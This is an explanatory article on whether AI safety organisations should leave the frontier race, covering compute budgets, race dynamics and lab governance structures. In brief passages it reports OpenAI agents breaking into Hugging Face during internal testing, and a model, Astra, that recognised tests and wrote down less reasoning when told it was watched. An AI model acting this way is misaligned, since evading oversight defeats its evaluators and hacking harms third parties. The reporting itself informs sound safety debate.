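# Should safety-focused AI organisations withdraw from competition? Separate labs, closed research and shared projects

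## What does it mean for an AI safety organisation to withdraw?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially from systems that their operators may lose control of. Some organisations founded for that purpose build and sell advanced AI. Others study it from outside, and a few build it, or plan to, without selling it. People in the field have long disagreed about which approach does the most good, partly because "withdraw" can mean anything from cancelling a product to giving up AI development.

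### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Engineers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over huge sets of data, adjusting the model with each round until it performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. This takes specialised chips, data centres to house them and a great deal of electricity, which the industry collectively calls "compute".

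In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute into three uses: serving customers, doing capability research to make models more able, and doing safety research to make them less likely to cause harm. All three run on the same chips, so a chip that is answering customers' questions is not testing a new model for dangerous behaviour.

Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Staying at the frontier costs far more, because most of the money goes on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on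 the final training runs of released models. The rest went on trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. A lab some way behind the leaders should be able to skip part of this exploration by reading the leaders' papers or studying their models, though Denain and Wu had figures for only three companies and found the evidence for such savings inconclusive.

Costs have grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

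Customers and investors pay for an AI lab's research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute. Less than a third of that compute went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. A lab that stops selling products therefore needs someone else to pay for its research.

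### Two kinds of research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists three branches of safety research: alignment, which tries to give a model the aims its makers intended; interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings; and the testing of finished models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has contributors from labs, governments and universities in 13 countries, also includes monitoring and controlling systems already in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse that nobody prevented.

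The line between safety research and capability research is blurred. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, and also makes it a better product. A 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay complained that the field barely separated the two, and that two of the biggest safety teams were inside the two biggest capability companies. The distinction still matters for competition because labs guard the two kinds of findings differently. Companies and countries compete over capability, but the *Singapore Consensus* says they often share an interest in research on managing risks, at least when it reveals no sensitive intellectual property.

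### Pressure and the race

Deployment pressure is pressure from customers, investors and rivals to release models soon, whether or not the safety work is finished. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent expected market forces to make firms release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". The *International AI Safety Report* makes the more cautious claim that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management.

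Rivals turn this pressure into a race. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, wrote in a post reported by Fortune (2025) that even if one lab wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can) responsibly, others "can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", and so everyone speeds up. Gan's model describes the same situation in economic terms. The first lab to arrive has the best odds of winning a commercial prize that it need not share, but a catastrophe would harm every lab, so each counts only part of the danger that its own speed adds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) uses the common term "race to the bottom" for the feared effect on safety, and cites earlier work that classes it as a collective action problem, in which all the labs would be better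 off cooperating but each believes that it gains by defecting.

Unilateral restraint means that a lab slows or stops development while its rivals remain free to continue. A common rule instead binds every competing lab to a limit on the speed of development. An organisation can restrain itself while it campaigns for a common rule.

### Six things to give up

Separation is the broad term for any arrangement that shields AI work from deployment pressure. An enclave is a body set apart so that it does not have to compete in the market, and it can be a company, a non-profit, a consortium or a state project. Withdrawal means leaving some part of the competition, and engagement means staying among the competing labs to do safety work there and influence the others. The table sorts the forms of separation by what the organisation gives up.

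| What is given up | Real or proposed example | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The parent company | Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 | Customers, investors and rivals, all as before |
| 2. Products | Safe Superintelligence Inc., founded in 2024, plans to sell nothing until it has a safe superintelligence | Investors and rivals |
| 3. Publication | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, made its new research private by default in 2018 | Whatever there was before, though rivals learn less |
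| 4. Public release of the strongest models | OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019 | Investors, rivals, and customers waiting for the model |
| 5. Frontier training | METR, a non-profit, evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI | Donors, and the labs whose models it needs to see |
| 6. Private ownership | "CERN for AI", a proposed international laboratory named after the European centre for particle physics | The governments that pay, and rival states |

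An organisation can withdraw in one of these ways and not the others. Safe Superintelligence is a straight-shot lab, one that plans to release nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people in all areas. The company says that its business model insulates its work from short-term commercial pressure, but also that it will "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It has therefore given up selling products for now, but still competes to build more capable AI. It also still has investors, and Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts its total reported funding at $8 billion. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, left their parent company over safety but built a business that sells AI to millions of people.

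A lab's lack of products does not show that it has a safety mission. Singh, citing The Economist, counts 29 independent labs founded over two years, which raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code. Their aims differ widely, and many may lack a product simply because their research is at an early stage.

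A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it inside the company, including to build the next model. This is known as internal deployment. Outsiders then see that the lab has released nothing for months, but its capability research may be running faster than before.

The fifth form is much cheaper than the others, which limits what an organisation can do with it. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is a non-profit meant to keep its research free from market and government pressure. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reports a starting team of 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in funding. At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, that sum would last less than seven hours. Such organisations also depend on the labs for access. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked the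 software company Hugging Face in 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, could examine OpenAI's internal records of the incident because OpenAI let them, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Many partial arrangements lie between private competition and a fully shared project, which is a single AI research or development body run jointly by several labs or governments. Felstead's list includes pooled compute for safety work, models that labs build together for testing, and agreements to pause if a model crosses a set threshold. An organisation can also promise to withdraw in the future. OpenAI's Charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

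### Exit and voice

The standard terms for this kind of choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Managers can learn from either response that something is wrong, but people who use voice also tell them what it is.

Exit and voice affect each other. Hirschman's example is a state school in decline. The parents who care most about education notice first, and many of them move their children to private schools. Their departure alerts the school's managers to a problem, but it also removes the people who could have said where the school was failing and kept complaining until somebody fixed it. Hirschman concluded that easy exit by the most concerned members can weaken voice, and that in such cases a tight monopoly, which leaves members nowhere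 else to go, might even be preferable. But exit can also strengthen voice. A believable threat to leave can make managers listen, and Hirschman later wrote about East Germany in 1989, where the stream of people leaving the country helped bring those who wanted to stay into the streets to protest.

By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, Fortune (2024) reported. Jan Leike left for Anthropic that year, saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Leaving is easy in this field, at least for the best-known people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes top researchers who keep moving between labs even after offers of enormous pay.

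Many of those who left also gave public warnings. CNN (2026) described a wave of such departures, including that of the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who warned that "the world is in peril." These people combined exit with voice, although someone who has left can no longer see what happens inside the organisation or object at the next meeting.

Hirschman wrote mainly about customers, but employees, unlike customers, can be fired for complaining. In October 2026, three former members of OpenAI's safety teams said the company had used pretexts to fire them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, KJZZ reported. The three said the firings had a chilling effect on the colleagues who remained. Whichever account is right, staff who think they may lose their jobs for using voice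 have more reason to choose exit.

The same terms apply to a whole lab. A company that stops training frontier models leaves the industry much as a researcher leaves a company, and it may lose its influence over what the other labs do. But AI researchers who leave a lab in protest have several times founded a new one, whereas the parents in Hirschman's example moved their children to a school that already existed. Some of these new labs have joined the race.

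### The case for withdrawal

People who favour withdrawal hold that the race is itself a large part of the danger, and that even a careful competitor adds to it. Much safety research studies existing models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if labs replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to learn from each one, while competition draws people and chips towards capability. On this view, a safety organisation that trains frontier models helps to shorten the time available for its own research. Commercial work also affects what its staff work on. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, some researchers at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI say that commercial pressures outweigh safety concerns, and a number have left in protest. An organisation outside the market can choose problems by how dangerous they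 are and spend as long on them as they need. It can also ask for limits on AI development without having a product that those limits would delay.

### The case for engagement

Those who favour engagement expect somebody to build advanced AI whatever the safety organisations do. Astral Codex Ten argued in 2022 that if the labs most open to arguments about safety slow down, the lead passes to the companies just behind them, which care less. Using invented dates, the essay compared getting superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 with getting it from Facebook in 2044. Four extra years might not make up for a less careful builder, though the essay granted that thirty might. A safety-minded lab with a clear lead could study its models at its own pace and hold them back until it trusted them. In the nearer term, the companies pay for safety teams, give them the latest models to work on, and will listen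 to proposals for common policies from people they regard as allies. Safety research also recruits from the wider community of AI researchers, most of whom like AI research. The essay warned that they might come to see a movement set on stopping their work the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

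## How does commercial competition affect safety work inside a lab?

A frontier lab has to order computing power long before it knows what it will earn. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, citing Reuters' reading of the company's draft prospectus for a public share sale, puts Anthropic's obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure at $518 billion or more over the coming decade. Anthropic cannot cancel about 80 per cent of its commitments, however little of the capacity it uses. Its customers have promised much less. Many of the largest have no long-term contract, and two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

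If a rival releases a better model, revenue can fall while the bills stay the same. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by 45 per cent in three months. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still considered that quarter disappointing and attributed this mainly to a period when rival models compared well with Anthropic's.

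Labs also have to keep investors confident. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the largest labs' plans, which cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the labs' current profits and perhaps more than they can raise themselves. But investors do not always push for speed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had weakened demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline.

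Anthropic could not get enough chips, but it had plenty of cash. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, and could have afforded to lose some sales.

### Dividing the chips

Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had, and Axios found the same shortage across the industry. A lab could therefore use any chip it gives to safety research to earn money immediately instead, or to speed up work on its next model.

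Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates what a lab gives up when it moves chips between safety research, capability research and serving customers. A lab that wants more safety research has to take chips from customers, which leaves it with fewer services to sell, or from capability research, which delays its next model. In Gan's baseline, halving the share for capability research slows progress to about 71 per cent of its former pace, rather than half, because the pace of research is not proportional to the chips it gets. A lab without competitors might accept either loss, but a lab in a race risks losing customers to a rival if it cuts services, or losing its lead if it delays its next model.

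According to the available figures, most labs spend more on research than on serving customers. The research figures combine capability and safety work. The rows for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the accounts that both companies published when they sold shares in January 2026.

| Lab | Period | Share of compute spending that went to research and development | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
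| OpenAI | 2024 | About 75% | Gan |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50% | Gan |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60% | Gan |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | 66% or more, including the company's own use of its models | Tom's Hardware |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 79% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | Epoch AI |

In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. For research that AI did by itself, the share was 12 per cent. If that week was typical, safety took very roughly 4 per cent of all the company's compute. Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. It also pointed out that some safety research needs skilled people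 more than chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even so, 6 per cent is far below the third of research budgets that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024.

Fewer figures are available on staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, but its prospectus does not give its spending on safety research, and Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Staff accounted for 15 per cent of total spending at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai.

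Gan worked through a scenario in which a lab at full speed runs a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure that is assumed rather than estimated. Raising safety's share of compute from 5 to about 15 per cent, with all of the increase taken from customers, cut the risk to 58 per cent without delaying any new capability. Doing most of the safety work early, so that its findings could protect everything that came later, cut the risk to 51 per cent with the same loss to customers. But in this model the lab's stock of chips grows at a fixed rate however much compute its customers get. A real lab that turned customers away would have less money for next year's chips, so the model leaves out one of the main reasons labs hesitate to do it.

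Gan also found that once research takes more than about 64 per cent of a lab's compute, the extra safety work should come out of capability research, because each chip removed there then delays progress by less. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 put it above that level. At least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers, although that figure includes free users and internal use. On this reckoning, society would lose least by moving compute to safety from capability research, which is the work a lab in a race is least willing to slow.

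Outsiders cannot yet check how any lab allocates its chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has said that it will let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures from inside the company.

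### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

The best-documented dispute over computing power for safety work took place at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, spoke to half a dozen people who knew the work of OpenAI's safety team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. All said that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and when the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's short summary of the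 article, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work.

Leike blamed the company's preference for products, which fits the mechanism described above. Kahn's sources also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. Five of them said the team's shortage of chips worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff forced the board to take Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start.

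The promise was vague. Nobody told the team whether it meant 5 per cent a year for four years or almost nothing until the fourth year, so managers could refuse a request without clearly breaking the promise. OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted the value of the research. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

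Kahn's sources described only the Superalignment team, so their accounts don't show whether managers were refusing every team because chips were scarce or refusing Superalignment more often because of their priorities. The case does show that a public promise did not protect a safety budget for even a year, although the company had called the work vital. Competition probably contributed, but a lab with no rivals could have broken the same promise because of the same boardroom quarrel.

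### Less time for testing

Release dates can also cut into testing time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models for dangerous abilities, when they once had months. People familiar with the process said the tests had become less thorough and blamed the pressure to keep ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Automation could well account for part of the change, but it would not explain why the testers thought they were finding less.

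That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. (Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy.) A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

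Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, takes the clause as a sign that OpenAI has built competition into its own rules. One argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on a model prevent few attacks if anyone can already plan a cyberattack with an equally capable unprotected one. But if several labs reason this way, one careless release gives all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's, which limits how far it could relax them, but OpenAI is still being compared with the least careful lab. The clause is evidence of what OpenAI plans to do under pressure, but does not show that it has ever relaxed its safeguards for this reason.

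A 2026 case is harder to interpret. OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and according to Rodriguez it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which may be the same pause. Either way, a leading lab briefly slowed down on its own, at considerable cost.

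Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. When researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it in September. Rodriguez attributes this to competition, because every week that a company holds back, rivals can win its customers, investors and best researchers. A few more weeks of the same tests would probably not have settled the matter, though, because the methods had stopped working well. A lab with no rival close behind could have held the model back until somebody found better methods, but OpenAI would have had to risk those losses for an unknown length of time.

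Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, so such concerns can sometimes outweigh commercial pressure. But Anthropic also warned investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. A warning that testing time might run short is weaker evidence than a report that it did, and companies about to sell shares tend to list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

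### When safety pays

Competition can also reward safety. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts, for example, will pay for one that follows instructions. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can control and understand. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's sales since then are at least consistent with his claim.

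However, customers can only pay for what they notice. They notice when a model ignores an instruction or invents a fact, but they can't easily tell whether it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, which is the problem Astra's testers ran into. The market therefore gives labs a strong reason to fix everyday failures and a much weaker one to look for rare or hidden ones.

Revenue also pays for more safety research than independent organisations can fund. Anthropic spent an estimated $5.9 billion or more on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, as in the sample week, Anthropic spent about $350 million on safety in six months, excluding salaries. LawZero started with less than a tenth of that amount. Whether the larger sum leads to more safety depends on the effects of the lab's other spending, since it spends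 many times as much on making its models more capable.

The law can change what is profitable. Felstead grants that labs have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or if they fear costly action by regulators. An accident is expensive even without regulation. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify a released model "at significant expense". If regulators required every lab to pass the same tests, careful labs would no longer lose sales by taking the time to do them.

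Legal pressure on labs to work safely has two weaknesses. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the largest disasters. Labs also help to shape the rules. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, even as its leaders called for restraint. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

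### What a lab without customers would escape

A lab that sold nothing would not need a new model every few months to keep its revenue. It would have no large client to lose when a rival pulled ahead, and no product to withdraw after an accident. It could also run research on all the chips that would otherwise be used to serve customers.

If Anthropic gave up its customers, it would free only about a quarter of its chips and lose the income that pays for the rest. Safety research would still have to compete for chips with capability research, which already uses far more of them than serving customers does.

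A lab with no other income would still have investors, and would depend on them more. They may be patient for years, but they expect the lab to build something valuable eventually, and they can compare its progress with its rivals' before deciding whether to invest more. The lab would also still have to compete for staff. Anthropic lists skilled researchers, along with compute and money, among the resources that safety work and model development compete for, and other labs want the same people. Researchers care about compute as well as pay. When Leike left OpenAI, he complained that his team had been "struggling for compute".

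A lab can fear being overtaken even if it has no customers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what Coxon described as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build superintelligence that improves itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Both were worried about who builds the most powerful system and how carefully, and a straight-shot lab is also competing to build that system.

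Governments also press labs to compete. According to Axios, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that week, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Officials who see AI as a race between countries have no reason to exempt a lab that has no customers, and they have the most power over labs that rely on the state for money, chips or electricity.

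## What happened when safety-minded founders set up their own labs?

Some founders have tried to use ownership and control arrangements to protect their labs from these pressures. DeepMind's founders sought guarantees from its buyer, Google. OpenAI's founders started it as a non-profit, and Anthropic's founders gave outside trustees the right to elect much of the board.

### DeepMind inside Google

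DeepMind started in London in 2010, aiming to build a general-purpose AI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. As part of the sale, the founders asked for a ban on military uses of their technology and for an ethics board to oversee how Google used it. Google agreed to set up a board but did not disclose its members.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. They feared that a single corporation would control the powerful AI they were trying to build, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profits, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly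 of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power while they could still refuse the sale. Afterwards, only Alphabet could grant them independence, and it had invested billions of dollars in AI. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. DeepMind, whose founders had wanted distance from Google's business, now builds Google's main AI models. An independent DeepMind might not have been more careful, though, since it would have needed someone else to pay for its computers.

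### OpenAI's non-profit and its Charter

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit counterweight to Google. Sam Altman had argued for such a project that May in an email to Elon Musk, later disclosed in court, saying that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. As a non-profit, OpenAI had no shareholders expecting a return, but it also couldn't raise money by selling shares, and it soon needed far more than donors were giving.

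OpenAI published its Charter in 2018. Dario Amodei, then its vice-president for research, wrote most of it, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. In the Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

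This stop-and-assist clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI. If two labs were equally advanced, each could easily conclude that the other did not yet qualify. The Charter also committed OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI's researchers therefore had to compete for the lead while being prepared to stop competing.

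OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger models, and left the non-profit in control of it. The subsidiary capped investors' returns at $100 for every dollar they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was meant to reduce the temptation to pursue profit without limit and release something catastrophically dangerous. The subsidiary's operating agreement, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Follow up*, put the company's duty to its mission and Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

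This protection was strong on paper, but a hundredfold return is still a powerful reason to grow, and staff now had a financial stake in the company too. Vox reported that OpenAI had raised more than $11 billion by mid-2023, most of it from Microsoft.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board consisted of three co-founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from that month, a majority of directors could add or remove members, and the board answered only to itself.

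On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, so Microsoft could not overrule them. However, Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them held equity in OpenAI, which was valued at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal had put that value at risk. After five days the board took Altman back. Of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

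Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the case with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman still runs OpenAI, and leading safety researchers and the directors most concerned about safety have left.

The crisis was an imperfect test of whether a non-profit board can stop an unsafe model. The directors were trying to remove Altman, a popular chief executive, and safety was reportedly only part of the reason. Former board members have since testified that he misled them. Employees who threatened to resign over his removal might have accepted a delay to one release. They may also have acted as much out of loyalty as for money, particularly as the board gave them little explanation.

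### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's need for capital then changed its structure. In April 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest $40 billion, part of it on condition that OpenAI moved to a more conventional form, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*. OpenAI's original proposal would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could object to the plan, and in October 2025 they accepted a version that kept the non-profit in control.

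The non-profit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The restructuring also removed the cap on returns. When it closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

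OpenAI agreed the Foundation's main powers with California in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to create other shares that can vote for directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
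- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

OpenAI's old operating agreement put the mission before profit in every decision, whereas the new rule does so only on safety and security. OpenAI has not publicly explained what those terms cover, according to the *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring. Whether to release a dangerous model is plainly a safety decision, but it is less clear that the rule covers how many chips a safety team gets, which was the subject of the Superalignment dispute.

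There is some evidence that the committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two model delays, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said the company had not pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long, but this is better evidence of a protective structure changing release dates than exists for either of the other labs.

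Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff to oversee the company. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Blocking a release would not have prevented that break-in, because it began during internal testing. To prevent the attack, the committee would have had to know what was happening inside the lab and step in much earlier.

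Nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which supervises the company, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment. The two exceptions are Kolter and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026 and also placed him on the safety committee. He had been one of the first trustees overseeing Anthropic.

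OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement around the time of the restructuring, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Fried thinks the change matters little as long as the Foundation keeps its veto.

The stop-and-assist clause may matter more. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, which contains the clause, as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Yet Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise out of a new statement of principles in April 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to confirm that it stood by the clause and explain how it would honour it.

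### Anthropic and its Trust

Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They told Vox they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. They also believed that safety research required experiments on the most advanced models, and that they would have to raise enough money to build those models.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but that status does not make its directors answerable to the public. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The founders therefore planned an additional body and included an early version of it in their first investment documents in 2021.

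Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that pays no dividends but lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, but trustees choose their own successors, and executives cannot veto their choices. The company expects the trustees to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on rare, high-stakes matters, such as making sure its leaders test for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

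According to Anthropic, the Trust elected one of the company's five directors in 2023, and its appointees became a majority of the board in 2026. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as a spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. To force a change of leadership, the trustees would have to elect directors willing to make it. This extra step makes a sudden dismissal less likely, though Gillian Hadfield, a law professor Anthropic consulted about the Trust, thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen at Anthropic.

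Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and gave shareholders a way to undo it. A large enough supermajority could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the concern that shareholders could override the trustees. Fried thinks this provision is why the structure might work, because trustees who can lose their positions will not go too far. Both views imply that the trustees would probably back down in a serious dispute with investors. That reassures investors, but it is a weakness if the dispute is about a dangerous and profitable model.

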